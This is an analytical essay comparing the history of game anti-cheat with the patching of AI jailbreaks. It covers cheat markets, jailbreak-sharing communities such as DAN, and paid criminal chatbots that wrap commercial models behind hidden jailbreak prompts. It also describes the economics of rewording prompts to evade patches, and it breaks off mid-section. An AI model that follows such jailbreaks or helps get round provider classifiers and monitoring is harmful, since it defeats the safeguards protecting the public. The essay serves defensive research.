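# What game anti-cheat history predicts for the patching of AI jailbreaks

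## Cheats, jailbreaks and the two contests

Cheating in online games means using software or hardware that gives a player information or abilities the game's rules do not allow. Game companies respond with anti-cheat, which is the software, data analysis and penalties they use to prevent, detect and punish cheating. Companies that offer AI models to the public have a similar but newer problem. They build safeguards to stop a model from helping with prohibited requests, and some users search for jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. A working cheat or jailbreak is a bypass, and a patch is a change that a company makes to stop a bypass it knows about.

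Anti-cheat software has been on the market since about 2000, so there are years of data on the contest between cheats and anti-cheat, including prices, ban counts and before-and-after figures. The record on jailbreaks is much shorter because chatbots became widely used only in late 2022. If the two contests work alike, the history of anti-cheat may show which defences against jailbreaks will last and which will hold for only a few days.

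### What a cheat needs from the game

An online game splits its work between two programs. The server, on the company's computers, keeps the official state of the match. The client, on the player's machine, draws the scene and reports the player's actions. The client often has to hold an opponent's position before he comes into view, so that it can draw him without delay when he steps out from behind a wall. That position is then in the machine's memory, hidden from the player only because the client does not draw it.

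The most popular cheats for shooting games exploit this. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of eleven competitive shooters and the trade in cheats for them, identifies two dominant types. Extra-sensory perception (ESP) cheats take opponents' locations, health and weapons from the game's memory, or from the steps that turn game data into a picture, and display them to the cheater. The best-known ESP cheat is the wallhack, which shows opponents through walls. The second type, the aimbot, points the weapon automatically, so it must both locate the target and control the player's aim. Early aimbots snapped straight onto the target, which other players and detection software can spot, so newer ones imitate the movement of a human hand.

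Scripts and bots automate more of the play. Michael VanKuipers, who wrote cheats for over a decade before joining the anti-cheat team at Riot Games, described both in 2018 for the company's strategy game League of Legends. A script attaches to the game client and uses its memory and functions to dodge attacks or carry out combinations of moves perfectly. He said most people who use scripts win only slightly more often. A bot plays in the person's place, usually to build up accounts for sale or to collect in-game currency. Lehtonen's *Comparative Study of Anti-cheat Methods in Video Games* (2020) sorts bots by how they reach the game. Some read the picture on the screen and simulate key presses and mouse clicks, others inject code into the client, and others send network messages while posing as the client.

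Nearly every cheat needs the game's memory, screen, inputs or network traffic, and each route leaves a different trace. A cheat that injects code changes the running game, which anti-cheat software can look for. A bot that reads the screen and presses keys changes nothing inside the game, so the defender has to find the bot program itself or notice that the play looks mechanical. Some cheats try to alter the match directly, for instance by making a character move faster or pass through walls, but a server that calculates movement itself can reject such changes.

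VanKuipers calls the client the most vulnerable part of any game, because it sits on a machine whose owner controls what else runs there. Collins and colleagues place cheats in a wider class that security researchers call man-at-the-end attacks, in which the attacker is the user of the device that holds the protected asset. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, which has to get past the machine's owner, a cheat has the owner's help.

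### Anti-cheat from PunkBuster to Vanguard

PunkBuster was the first major commercial anti-cheat program. Tony Ray founded Even Balance to develop it after bad experiences with cheaters in Team Fortress Classic, and announced a test version in September 2000. PunkBuster searched the memory of each player's computer for signatures, which are patterns characteristic of known cheats, and could also check whether the player had modified the game's files. Larger studios soon wanted it. Todd Hollenshead, then head of id Software, told ABC News, in *Cheaters Never Prosper*, that his company had tried to stamp out the cheats for its shooter Quake III and realised that "we were fighting a losing battle." id Software contracted with Even Balance for its next game, Return to Castle Wolfenstein.

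Valve, the publisher of Counter-Strike, turned down an offer from Even Balance and released its own system, Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), in 2002. VAC worked in much the same way. Its first bans lasted 24 hours, but by 2005 new bans were permanent. In 2004 the German developer Bastian Suter released BattlEye as an add-on for Battlefield Vietnam. Blizzard Entertainment launched Warden for World of Warcraft in September 2005, and Easy Anti-Cheat followed in 2006. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, has owned Easy Anti-Cheat since 2018.

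Lehtonen's history of PunkBuster, VAC and Warden traces all three to waves of cheating that were driving paying players away. In each case, the company responded with a program that scanned what else was running on the player's computer. All three are proprietary, so outsiders know only in outline how they work.

From the mid-2010s, anti-cheat systems gained deeper access to players' computers. BattlEye added a component that runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, which can inspect and control every program. Vanguard, which Riot Games released with its shooter Valorant in April 2020, went further by starting with Windows. In *Game Security*, an overview written a few weeks later for the security firm NCC Group, Appleby (2020) saw it as the next step in an arms race. Riot extended Vanguard to League of Legends in April 2024. Since June 2026, Vanguard has needed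 to run only while a game is open, provided the computer meets a list of newer security requirements.

Another line of defence looks for cheating in the server's record of the match instead of scanning the player's computer. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a proposal for detecting cheats in shooters, explains why. A cheater can escape a scan by gaining higher privileges than the scanner or by changing the cheat's signature, but to win he still has to outperform other players, and the server's record of how he does so can be used as evidence against him. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) lists this server-side analysis as one family of defences, alongside software that makes the client hard to tamper with, kernel drivers, and designs that move sensitive data into protected areas of the processor.

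### Jailbreaks and the layers around a model

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to users' prompts. Most people use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Providers want these models to refuse some requests, such as for help building weapons or stealing passwords. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to help anyway. Kai Shu of Emory University told Communications of the ACM, in *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, that models are especially susceptible to attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, which lead the model step by step to an answer it would have refused to give if asked directly.

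The safeguards around a hosted model come in layers:

- Refusal training works on the model itself. The developer rewards refusals of prohibited requests during training, often using human judgements of the model's answers. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, said in the same article that this became less effective once attackers had automated techniques.
- Classifiers are separate models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and flag or block prohibited content. Anthropic trains its versions from a written set of rules about what is allowed, so that a question about mustard gets an answer and a question about mustard gas does not.
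- Account monitoring looks at what a user does over many requests. A provider can suspend an account that keeps probing the limits, much as a game company bans a player.

VanKuipers divides Riot's work into prevention, detection and deterrence, and these layers fit that division fairly well. Refusal training and blocking classifiers are prevention, classifiers that only flag are detection, and the threat of losing an account is deterrence. All of them depend on the provider hosting the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run and alter, avoids the provider's classifiers and account monitoring and can try to train away the refusals.

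Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as most questions about making biological weapons, while a narrow one works on only a few. This affects how much work an attacker has to do, because a universal jailbreak, once found, can be used for many questions, while an attacker relying on narrow ones may have to search again for each request.

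### The shared cycle

Both contests run through the same five steps.

1. Discovery: someone finds a bypass. A cheat developer studies the game's code and memory, and a jailbreaker tries out prompts, by hand or with automated search.
2. Sharing: the finder passes the bypass on, free or for money, through forums, private groups and online shops.
3. Detection: the company learns that the bypass exists and what it looks like. Appleby points out that a game company needs a copy of a cheat before it can write a signature for it, so it has to buy the cheat or recover it after players report someone. The provider of a hosted model receives every attempted jailbreak on its own servers, but still has to recognise it among ordinary requests.
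4. Patch: the company ships new detection code, retrains a classifier or retrains the model.
5. Adaptation: attackers modify the bypass until it works again or look for a new one. Some move to another method, product or provider, which is called displacement.

Lehtonen expects the cycle to repeat as long as a game stays online. Priyanshu predicts a similar cycle for models, with attackers and defenders repeatedly overtaking each other.

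A World of Warcraft bot called Glider went through the whole cycle of detection and evasion within a few months of 2005, according to *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), a US federal appeals court opinion. In March a programmer named Michael Donnelly wrote Glider for his own use. It moved the mouse and pressed keys to advance a character while its owner was away, and it had no features for avoiding detection. That summer Donnelly began selling it through his company, MDY, for $15 to $25 a licence. In September Blizzard launched a detection program called Warden, which recognised Glider, and immediately banned most Glider users. MDY modified the bot and added a subscription, Glider Elite, which offered extra protection from detection for $5 a month. After that Warden caught Glider only occasionally. By September 2008 MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5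 million.

In a November 2005 email, Donnelly explained that Blizzard had limited staff for development and testing, and that every change to its detection code risked banning innocent customers or crashing their games. MDY therefore tried to make it "bad business" for Blizzard to keep looking for Glider. Each round of detection and evasion uses the defender's resources too, and an attacker who needs fewer per round may outlast the defender. Blizzard was meanwhile spending $940,000 a year answering complaints about bots.

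### Changed costs or another round

Glider also shows why the number of bans is a poor measure of a defence. Warden's first bans, in September 2005, hit most Glider users' accounts and forced MDY to rework its product. But the damage did not last, and the bans seem mainly to have started another round of evasion and detection. MDY even made money from it by charging customers $60 a year, on top of the licence, for extra protection. That made cheating more expensive, though hardly prohibitively so, given how many licences sold.

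A defence, in games or around models, should be judged by whether it changes the attacker economics or only sets off another round of bypass and patch. Attacker economics has four parts: how much money and effort it takes to find a bypass, how long the bypass works, how many people can use it, and what each use costs them. A patch that stops a cheat until a modified version appears two days later has shortened the life of that cheat but left the other three parts nearly unchanged. A defence that forces every cheat developer to acquire rare skills, or every user to replace a valuable account, also makes all later rounds harder for attackers. VanKuipers makes a related complaint about his own industry, writing that for many years most studios let cheaters play a few games before detecting and removing them, and the barrier to creating a new cheat stayed relatively low.

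Asking whether bypasses still exist is much less informative. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for all eleven games they studied, including those with the most advanced anti-cheat, so every system fails that test equally. AI companies have also come to reason about effort. In remarks reported by Communications of the ACM, Mrinank Sharma, speaking as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, asked how much effort a jailbreak would take. He argued that requiring enough effort deters many people, without calling the company's classifiers bulletproof.

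Three differences limit how far results from games carry over to models. A cheat runs on the cheater's own computer, while a hosted model runs on the provider's machines and the attacker can only send it inputs. A jailbreak is often a piece of text that anyone can copy for free, whereas the seller of a commercial cheat can restrict it to paying customers. A cheater who evades detection spoils some matches before being banned, but one complete answer to a request for help with a weapon may do harm that no later ban can undo.

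## How bypasses are found, shared and sold

### From a forum thread to a shop

Developing a new cheat starts with reverse engineering the game, and Collins and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A developer can read the program's code without running it, looking for useful functions or missing checks, or run the game and watch its memory to find the values for health, ammunition and opponents' positions. Anti-cheat software obstructs both methods, and people who want to get around it share what they learn in public. Collins and colleagues searched five forums and blogs used for this: UnKnoWnCheaTs, GuidedHacking, OwnedCore, MPGH and Secret.club. They found enough information there to bypass most anti-cheat systems, and they consider such sites the best public source on how those systems work.

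Anti-cheat companies probably follow the same discussions. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Collins, Muench and Chothia's *Watching the Watchers* described a flawed hardware driver that attackers can use to get their own code into the kernel. The driver turned up on UnKnoWnCheaTs, and BattlEye blocked it. Criminals also used it in ransomware attacks, so makers of business security software had to block it too. The speakers concluded that cheats and anti-cheat move faster than malware and business security software.

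Forum posts mostly help other developers. A player who only wants to win needs a finished product that runs on an ordinary copy of Windows, and a few dozen well-organised shops sell them. Some shops write their own cheats, while others resell the work of several developers. Customers subscribe for between a day and three months and pay by card, PayPal or cryptocurrency. Most products bundle a wallhack with an aimbot, and they differ mainly in how much they display and how reliable the seller says they are. Many shops publish customer reviews, and most have a status page that lists which cheats currently work and which ones anti-cheat systems detect.

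Collins and colleagues found no sign of scams or malware on the popular sites. They put this down to incentives, since a shop earns more from a subscriber who renews than from one it scams, and reviews would soon expose a dishonest seller. It also helps that selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, so shops can advertise openly and take ordinary payments.

### How big the trade in cheats is

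Cheat sellers do not publish accounts, so the Birmingham team estimated their income from web traffic. They began with about 20 sites from Google searches and used SimilarWeb, a service that measures website traffic, to find similar ones until it returned no new names. They left out sites with fewer than 5,000 visits a month, abandoned sites, and Chinese and Korean ones. That left 80, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. For each site they took the average monthly traffic from August to October 2023 and the mean price of a month's access, and calculated:

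monthly revenue = monthly visits × share of visits that end in a purchase × mean monthly price

The first and last terms come from data on the sites themselves. The middle one is a range that the software company Salesforce gives for online shops in general, 0.7% to 4%.

A shop named Sky Cheats, for instance, had 197,463 visits a month and a mean price of $92.43. If 0.7% of visits ended in a purchase, it took in about $128,000 a month, and if 4% did, about $730,000. EngineOwning had two and a half times the traffic but charged only $13.80, so its estimated revenue under the same assumptions is $49,000 to $281,000 a month. For all 80 sites together, the estimate is 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million in revenue a year. At either end of the range, the average buyer spends about $35 a month.

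Collins and colleagues then looked for evidence that the borrowed percentages suit this market, starting with Discord, a chat service where some shops run servers for their customers. Discord forbids the open sale of cheats, so few of these servers label customers reliably. On the busiest, Sky Cheats' server, 1,826 of 12,167 members were online. Of those online, 145 were labelled as non-customers, which left 1,681 customers. The traffic model predicted 1,045 to 5,971 customers. The true number could be well above 1,681, since many customers would have been offline or not on Discord at all.

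The researchers counted 1,188 active customers at Cheat Army, a smaller shop. They compared this count with the range for Sky Cheats, apparently by mistake. Based on the traffic in their table, Cheat Army should have between 218 and 1,244 customers, so the count still falls within the correct range, near the top.

Court records point to higher sales than the model estimates. Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, sued a shop named Veteran Cheats and obtained payment processor records showing 5,848 sales of Destiny 2 cheats in 19 months. The model's upper estimate for that period was 3,699. In a Chinese case, investigators estimated that one leading site had an income of at least $350,000 a month, towards the upper end of the model's range for the largest shops.

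So the upper half of the range is more likely than the lower, though two Discord servers and two court cases are weak evidence for a figure covering 80 sites. The nearly sixfold spread comes entirely from the borrowed percentages. The formula also counts every purchase as a month's access at the site's mean price, although shops sell single days and buyers may prefer cheaper products. However, the estimate leaves out sales through forums, Asian sites and everything people share for free. Collins and colleagues are confident that the number of regular cheaters exceeds their upper bound. They may well be right, but that would not make the revenue estimate more reliable.

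In their 2025 talk they gave only the upper figure, roughly 174,000 users at any time. They also said the top sites make about $5 million a year and that a cheat can earn more than malware or the rewards companies pay for reported security flaws. Even the lower estimate is enough to support several full-time developers.

### The communities around jailbreak prompts

People began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known early one was DAN, short for "do anything now", which told the model to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had tagged or posted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

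Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. The most active of these published 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared. New jailbreaks tended to start on Reddit or Discord and reach prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, however, about three quarters of new jailbreaks came from those websites.

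Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similar wording. Nine in ten families were small, and on average two accounts shared each of these for 42 days before it disappeared. The larger families circulated for 208 days on average, with 24 accounts spreading them across seven sources. DAN and its close variants first appeared on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading in October.

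These figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which can stay online long after it stops working. Shen and colleagues therefore tested the larger families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbid. The prompts got an answer 69% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version, and 10% on the November version. Prompts that anyone could read on Reddit had thus kept working for months before OpenAI evidently added a safeguard. Even then, automatically rewording the prompts restored part of their success, usually in fewer than ten attempts.

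More recent data suggest that a random prompt from a forum is now much less useful. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, the code-sharing site GitHub 18% and security forums 8%. The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and a prompt that worked on one model often failed on another. In 2023, the best prompts written for ChatGPT worked on several other companies' models more than 90% of the time.

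The 2.0% is not comparable with Shen's percentages. Many of the 71 rewritings may have spoiled the prompt, and an attacker needs only one version that works. Nearly half of all attempts also ended in answers that were neither a refusal nor clear help. Gasmi and colleagues also scored the prompts for risk, and none scored above 47 out of 100. They infer that severe jailbreaks are rare in community forums, but people who find severe ones may not post them there.

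A larger study from the same year supports the view that jailbreaking is mostly an amateur activity. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats in a set of more than two million chatbot conversations, including some from hacking events. They found almost no difference on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and reading difficulty, and attempts did not become more complex over time. However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt when software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a successful one when it rated the model's words as toxic too. This method would miss a politely worded request for help with a weapon but count an exchange of insults as a successful jailbreak.

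### Paid access to models without limits

Some people do charge for jailbreaks. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 14 services that sold a chatbot for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Monthly plans cost between about $65 and $199. Other services charged per message or charged a single fee, as little as $10 for one called Evil-GPT.

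The products behind the brand names were often modest. XXXGPT, at $90 a month, was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt in front of it. Several others ran on "uncensored" models that would answer anything. Lin and colleagues list BadGPT, at $120 a month, as running on an ordinary censored model, so its customers may have paid for very little. WormGPT, the best known service, took in more than $28,000 in two months. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other WormGPT buyers reported the same.

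Cheat shops and sellers of criminal chatbots both offer monthly subscriptions at similar prices. The shops have reviews, card payments and renewing customers, but the chatbot sellers work anonymously, and their buyers have nowhere to complain if they lose their money. WormGPT's $14,000 a month is about a ninth of the lower estimate for Sky Cheats.

By the end of 2025 the market had consolidated somewhat around a few lasting "jailbreak-as-a-service" providers, according to Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. These providers sell access to commercial models with a bypass already in place, even when they advertise an independent model. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month in cryptocurrency, is advertised as running on its own models and servers. At the cheaper end, Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent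 AI crime ops* relays figures from the security company Group-IB, which found several vendors charging from $30 a month, with more than 1,000 users between them. By comparison, the low estimate for shops selling game cheats is 30,000 buyers a month.

Paid services also face strong competition from free ones. ReliaQuest, a security company that reviewed dark-web forums, found that most criminals there prefer to jailbreak a mainstream model or switch to an open-weight one with fewer restrictions, because this is cheaper and more reliable than building their own. Rapid7, another security company, similarly describes the usual choice at the low end of the market as free tools or stolen access, meaning someone else's account with a legitimate provider. It says prices above that level are too volatile to be more than a rough guide. Paubox reports a forum user buying stolen Claude login sessions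 in bulk, which make the buyer's activity appear under a paying customer's name.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against such criminals and have some interest in making the market look active. Even so, their evidence suggests that the market is small.

### Rented software and copied text

The difference in size probably depends largely on what the customer is buying. A cheat needs constant repair. Collins, Muench and Chothia explained in their talk that a cheat finds a player's health or position by following a fixed path through the game's memory, and that someone has to work out these paths again whenever the developers rebuild the game. Each anti-cheat update can force further changes. A leaked copy therefore loses its value within weeks or even days, and customers have a reason to renew. The seller can also have the program check for a valid licence each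 time it starts.

A jailbreak prompt has no such protection. It is about a page of text that needs no installation, and the first buyer can post it on Reddit. It keeps working for everyone who has it until the provider changes something. The seller may then have no quick repair and has to look for a new bypass, which they may not find. Someone who sells only the text must therefore charge little, and ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a forum user who said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots.

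Sellers can get around this by hiding the prompt from customers. The customer types a question into the seller's website, which adds the jailbreak and passes both to a commercial model. This lets the seller rent out the use of a prompt that customers could otherwise copy, and XXXGPT worked this way. However, all the customers' requests pass through the seller's accounts with the provider, which can see the requests and shut down the accounts. A cheat seller does not depend on the game company in this way. Jailbreak sellers can instead host a modified open-weight model, which no provider can switch off, but customers can then download a similar model themselves.

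The same split between free and paid appears in communities whose members use AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) compares two of them and finds that 4chan users mainly discuss jailbroken general-purpose models and models that anyone can download, while most of the sharing on Reddit promotes commercial apps.

Because selling prompts earns so little, people look for jailbreaks mostly for other reasons. Some want the answers for themselves, others enjoy the puzzle or want recognition, and a few hope for a reward from the company. These motives keep fewer people at it for long than a salary would, as the 28 persistent accounts among 803 suggest, but they are harder for a company to remove. A game company can hurt a cheat business by making its product expensive to maintain, and cheat prices do rise with the strength of the anti-cheat. A hobbyist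 who gives his prompt away has no profit to lose. Since hobbyists don't charge for their work, the price of a jailbreak is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

### Publishing a jailbreak or keeping it

What happens to a jailbreak depends on why the finder wanted it. Someone who wants recognition has to publish the prompt, which makes it free to every user and lets the provider test it and train against it immediately. A game company, by contrast, usually has to obtain a cheat before it can respond. Public jailbreaks will therefore probably have more users than private ones but stop working sooner.

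The 2023 data only partly support this, since well-known prompts were almost as effective after OpenAI's June update as before it. Publication makes a quick patch possible but doesn't guarantee one. Jailbreakers still seem to have believed that publishing prompts made them easier to detect. One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In comments, Discord users explicitly asked one another not to repost the prompts in public, so that the prompts would escape detection.

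Copying also lets people use bypasses they could not have found themselves. Creo and colleagues found that most people never get beyond simple attempts, so safeguards need only withstand simple attempts most of the time. They warn that this balance is fragile because a researcher could publish a more sophisticated method that ordinary users copy before providers adapt. An elaborate game cheat spreads more slowly because someone has to build it into a product and maintain it.

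Pliny the Liberator, the most prominent jailbreaker, has usually published his jailbreaks immediately. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also opened a $500,000 challenge for researchers who reported new risks. Pliny instead announced his jailbreak on social media, with a list of the prohibited subjects on which he had obtained answers (Dataconomy, 2025). Even if he had reported it to OpenAI first, the company could not have patched the copies already downloaded, because GPT-OSS runs on users' own machines.

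In June 2026 he claimed another jailbreak, of Claude Fable 5, shortly after Anthropic released it on 9 June. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the claim, saying the examples he posted did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Others made similar claims. ZeroFox found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram, but on 10 June a user of a Russian-language forum described a way past some of the model's restrictions on security topics and shared the complete file with an explanation, apparently for free.

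Then in July 2026 Pliny said he had a universal technique and was withholding it. Outsiders cannot test this claim, and the dispute in June is a reason for caution. Still, the announcement shows that even someone whose reputation rests on publishing techniques may choose to withhold one. One possible reason is that he fears what governments might do. On 12 June Anthropic had announced a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Whatever led to that order, a jailbreaker who wants powerful models to stay available might now hesitate to publicise ways to misuse them.

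If the technique exists and works, keeping it private limits how many people can use it, but also leaves the provider without an example to train against. Anthropic or OpenAI might still notice it in their own traffic if the jailbreaker uses it on their hosted models and their monitoring can recognise an unfamiliar attack. If other skilled jailbreakers also kept their techniques private, the number of working prompts on public forums would fall even though the models were no safer, so counts of public jailbreaks would be a misleading measure of a safeguard's success.

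## When a defence changes what an attack costs

The number of banned accounts or posted jailbreaks doesn't measure the cost of the next bypass. A small model of costs and income helps show which defences raise that cost. Collins and colleagues gathered enough data on the prices and uptime of game cheats to test part of the model.

### How long a cheat has to last

A cheat developer spends money before the first sale and earns it back month by month:

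profit = (uptime × customers × monthly price × months of life) − development cost

Uptime is the share of time in which the seller lists the cheat as working. The formula assumes that customers pay only for working days, for instance because the seller extends subscriptions after an outage. A cheat's life ends when a change to the game or its anti-cheat forces the developer to start again instead of repairing it. Setting profit to zero gives the break-even life:

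break-even life = development cost ÷ (uptime × customers × monthly price)

A developer who expects the cheat to stop working sooner than this has no financial reason to build it. The table shows the calculation for two hypothetical sellers, using made-up numbers.

| | Seller in a weakly defended game | Seller in a strongly defended game |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Uptime | 90% | 50% |
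| Customers | 500 | 300 |
| Monthly price | $20 | $100 |
| Monthly income | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Break-even life | 1.1 months | 8 months |

Suppose the game companies block both cheats after three months. The seller in the weakly defended game has made $17,000, and the other seller has lost $75,000. Patching at that speed deters a developer only if the cheat was expensive to build. To drive out the cheaper cheat with patches alone, the company would have to block every new version within about 34 days.

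Most cheats also need constant repair, which the first formula leaves out. Upkeep reduces monthly income:

break-even life = development cost ÷ (monthly income − monthly upkeep)

If the seller in the strongly defended game spends $10,000 a month on repairs, the cheat must last 24 months to break even, up from 8. At $15,000 a month, it never breaks even. A defence that forces attackers to keep spending every month can therefore close a business that could have absorbed a large one-off cost.

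### What a shared jailbreak costs its users

Most jailbreaks have no seller, so the useful figure is the cost of each use:

cost per use = discovery cost ÷ uses before the patch + chance of a ban × price of a new account + time lost

Again with invented numbers, suppose someone spends $5,000 worth of time finding a prompt, and people use it 10,000 times before the provider patches it. Discovery costs 50 cents per use. A 1% chance of losing a $20 account adds 20 cents, and the few minutes it takes to look up and paste the prompt might be worth $1, for a total of $1.70 per use. If the provider patches the prompt after only 100 uses, the total is $51.20. If the provider leaves the prompt working but bans the account in half of all uses, the total is $11.50.

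These totals are averages over everyone involved. The person who finds a jailbreak does all the work of discovery and may not mind, since many jailbreakers enjoy the search. Someone who copies the prompt from a forum only spends time and risks a ban. A quick patch matters to that person mainly because they have to look for another prompt, which takes a few minutes if someone has posted one but otherwise means doing all the work of discovery themselves.

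Bans also add to the cost of cheating in games. In 2014 a reporter for PC Gamer's *Hacks! An investigation into the million-dollar business of video game cheating* bought a Counter-Strike cheat for $10.95 a month and was banned. To return, he would have had to buy another copy of the game for $15, and he gave up. John Gibson, president of the studio Tripwire Interactive, told him that the number of cheaters rose whenever one of its games went on sale, because people with banned accounts stocked up at $3 a copy. With one ban a month, the reporter's cheat would cost $25.95 a month if each new copy of the game cost $15, and $13.95 if each cost $3.

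### Which cost each defence raises

Different defences act on different parts of the two formulas.

| Defence | Effect on a cheat seller | Effect on a jailbreak user |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one known bypass | Shorter life, some days of downtime | Fewer uses before the patch |
| Hiding what triggered detection | Higher development cost | Higher discovery cost |
| Kernel and hardware checks | Higher development cost and upkeep, lower uptime | None, since a hosted model runs on the provider's machines |
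| Classifiers on prompts and answers | None | Higher discovery cost, more time lost on failed attempts |
| Keeping secrets on the server | Less for the cheat to read, so less to sell | Already in place for hosted models |
| Faster bans and costlier accounts | Fewer customers | Higher chance of a ban, higher price of a new account |
| Lawsuits and arrests | Higher running costs or the end of the shop | Little effect on people who share prompts for free |

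It also matters whether a defence makes attackers do extra work once or repeatedly. In early 2020, in Riot's developer series */dev*, an engineer on the company's anti-cheat team who writes as mirageofpenguins gave an example of one-off work. Riot began to encrypt much more of the League of Legends client in June 2018. In the first week, the measured share of ranked games with a scripter fell to 0.0%, from a peak of 4.4% two years earlier. Riot expected cheat developers to need six months to understand the new client well enough to get their most common scripts working again, but they needed only about 85 days.

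Other defences make cheat developers repeat their work. In their 2025 talk, Collins and colleagues described a system that gives each player's copy of the game its own memory layout and code arrangement, then changes both at fairly regular intervals. A cheat developer can make a separate cheat for every version or write one that works out the layout for itself. The speakers called both options time-consuming, and the second is also hard. A developer who succeeds at the second only has to do that work once, so even this defence may become somewhat less effective over time.

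This suggests that a defence has changed the economics of an attack if, once attackers have had time to adapt, the next bypass is still harder to find, stops working sooner, reaches fewer people or costs more per use than before. If none of these is true, the defence only delayed attackers. Riot's encryption is a mixed case. Scripts came back within three months, but by early 2020 the larger sellers had stopped trying to evade Riot's detection, and smaller ones were charging up to $300 for a private cheat they promised was undetected. Riot had also changed how it timed its bans, so these changes in the market cannot be attributed to the encryption alone.

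### Why attackers keep using old methods

Development cost also affects when attackers look for new methods. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies criminals who attack large numbers of ordinary computers with exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in a program. These attackers had used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, although security advice often assumes that attackers will use every flaw they can.

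Allodi and colleagues explain this with fixed costs. An exploit takes a lot of work to build and very little to maintain. Its targets disappear gradually as people install patches, so that the number left after time *t* is

computers still open to attack = *N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

where *N* is the number of computers, *θ* the share that had the flaw at the start, and *λ* the rate at which owners patch it. The attacker's best strategy is to wait and build a new exploit only when the old one no longer earns enough. The wait is longer when development costs more. It is shorter when each computer brings in more money or when the new exploit reaches many additional computers. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no additional computers, so the model predicts that attackers will rarely build one.

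The three researchers tested these predictions on up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers protected by the security company Symantec. About 20% of pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. A new attack became more likely to target a different flaw than the same one only after roughly 800 days. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), which presented an earlier version of the model, put the life of an exploit at about two years and found that new exploits arrived in step with software updates.

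Internet Explorer 7 was the one clear exception to the rule of one exploit per version. Attackers used two exploits for it, but the second was little more than the first with the code rearranged and variables renamed, so it took almost no work to develop. Reworded jailbreaks are similar. Automatic rewording takes little effort, and it made some of the prompts that OpenAI had blocked by late 2023 work again.

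The regression explains only about 13% of the variation in how many computers were attacked, and a shortage of skilled exploit developers could produce a similar pattern. Computer owners patch slowly and unevenly, so an old exploit keeps working on some machines for years, whereas the provider of a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone on the same day. Old jailbreaks should therefore work until the provider acts, but not long afterwards. In both cases, attackers with a working method have little reason to look for another, so a long period without new jailbreaks may only mean that the old ones still work.

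Allodi and colleagues treat upkeep as negligible because attackers can disguise the same malicious program automatically in minutes. They say their model would need revising if defenders widely used detection that recognised every variant of an attack. Game cheats already need a lot of upkeep, while jailbreaks need little as long as rewording works. If a classifier recognised all versions of a prompt, attackers would have to search for a new jailbreak each time instead of rewording the old one.

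But attacks may be getting cheaper to develop. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on an automated search for flaws in the Linux kernel. Each working exploit cost an average of $359 in model usage to develop, or $1,279 including the rest of the process, and OpenAI presents both figures as upper bounds. In their own simulation, which uses invented costs, Jiang and colleagues find that the best order for patching depends on the attacker's development cost. Defenders do better to start with the flaws already under attack when that cost is high, and with the most dangerous flaws, attacked or not, when it is low. If the same holds for jailbreaks, cheap automated search would make it less useful to patch known prompts one by one.

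### Strength, price and uptime in eleven shooters

Data from cheat shops can test two predictions of the seller's formula. A stronger anti-cheat should reduce uptime. It should also raise development cost, and sellers should pass at least some of that on in their prices.

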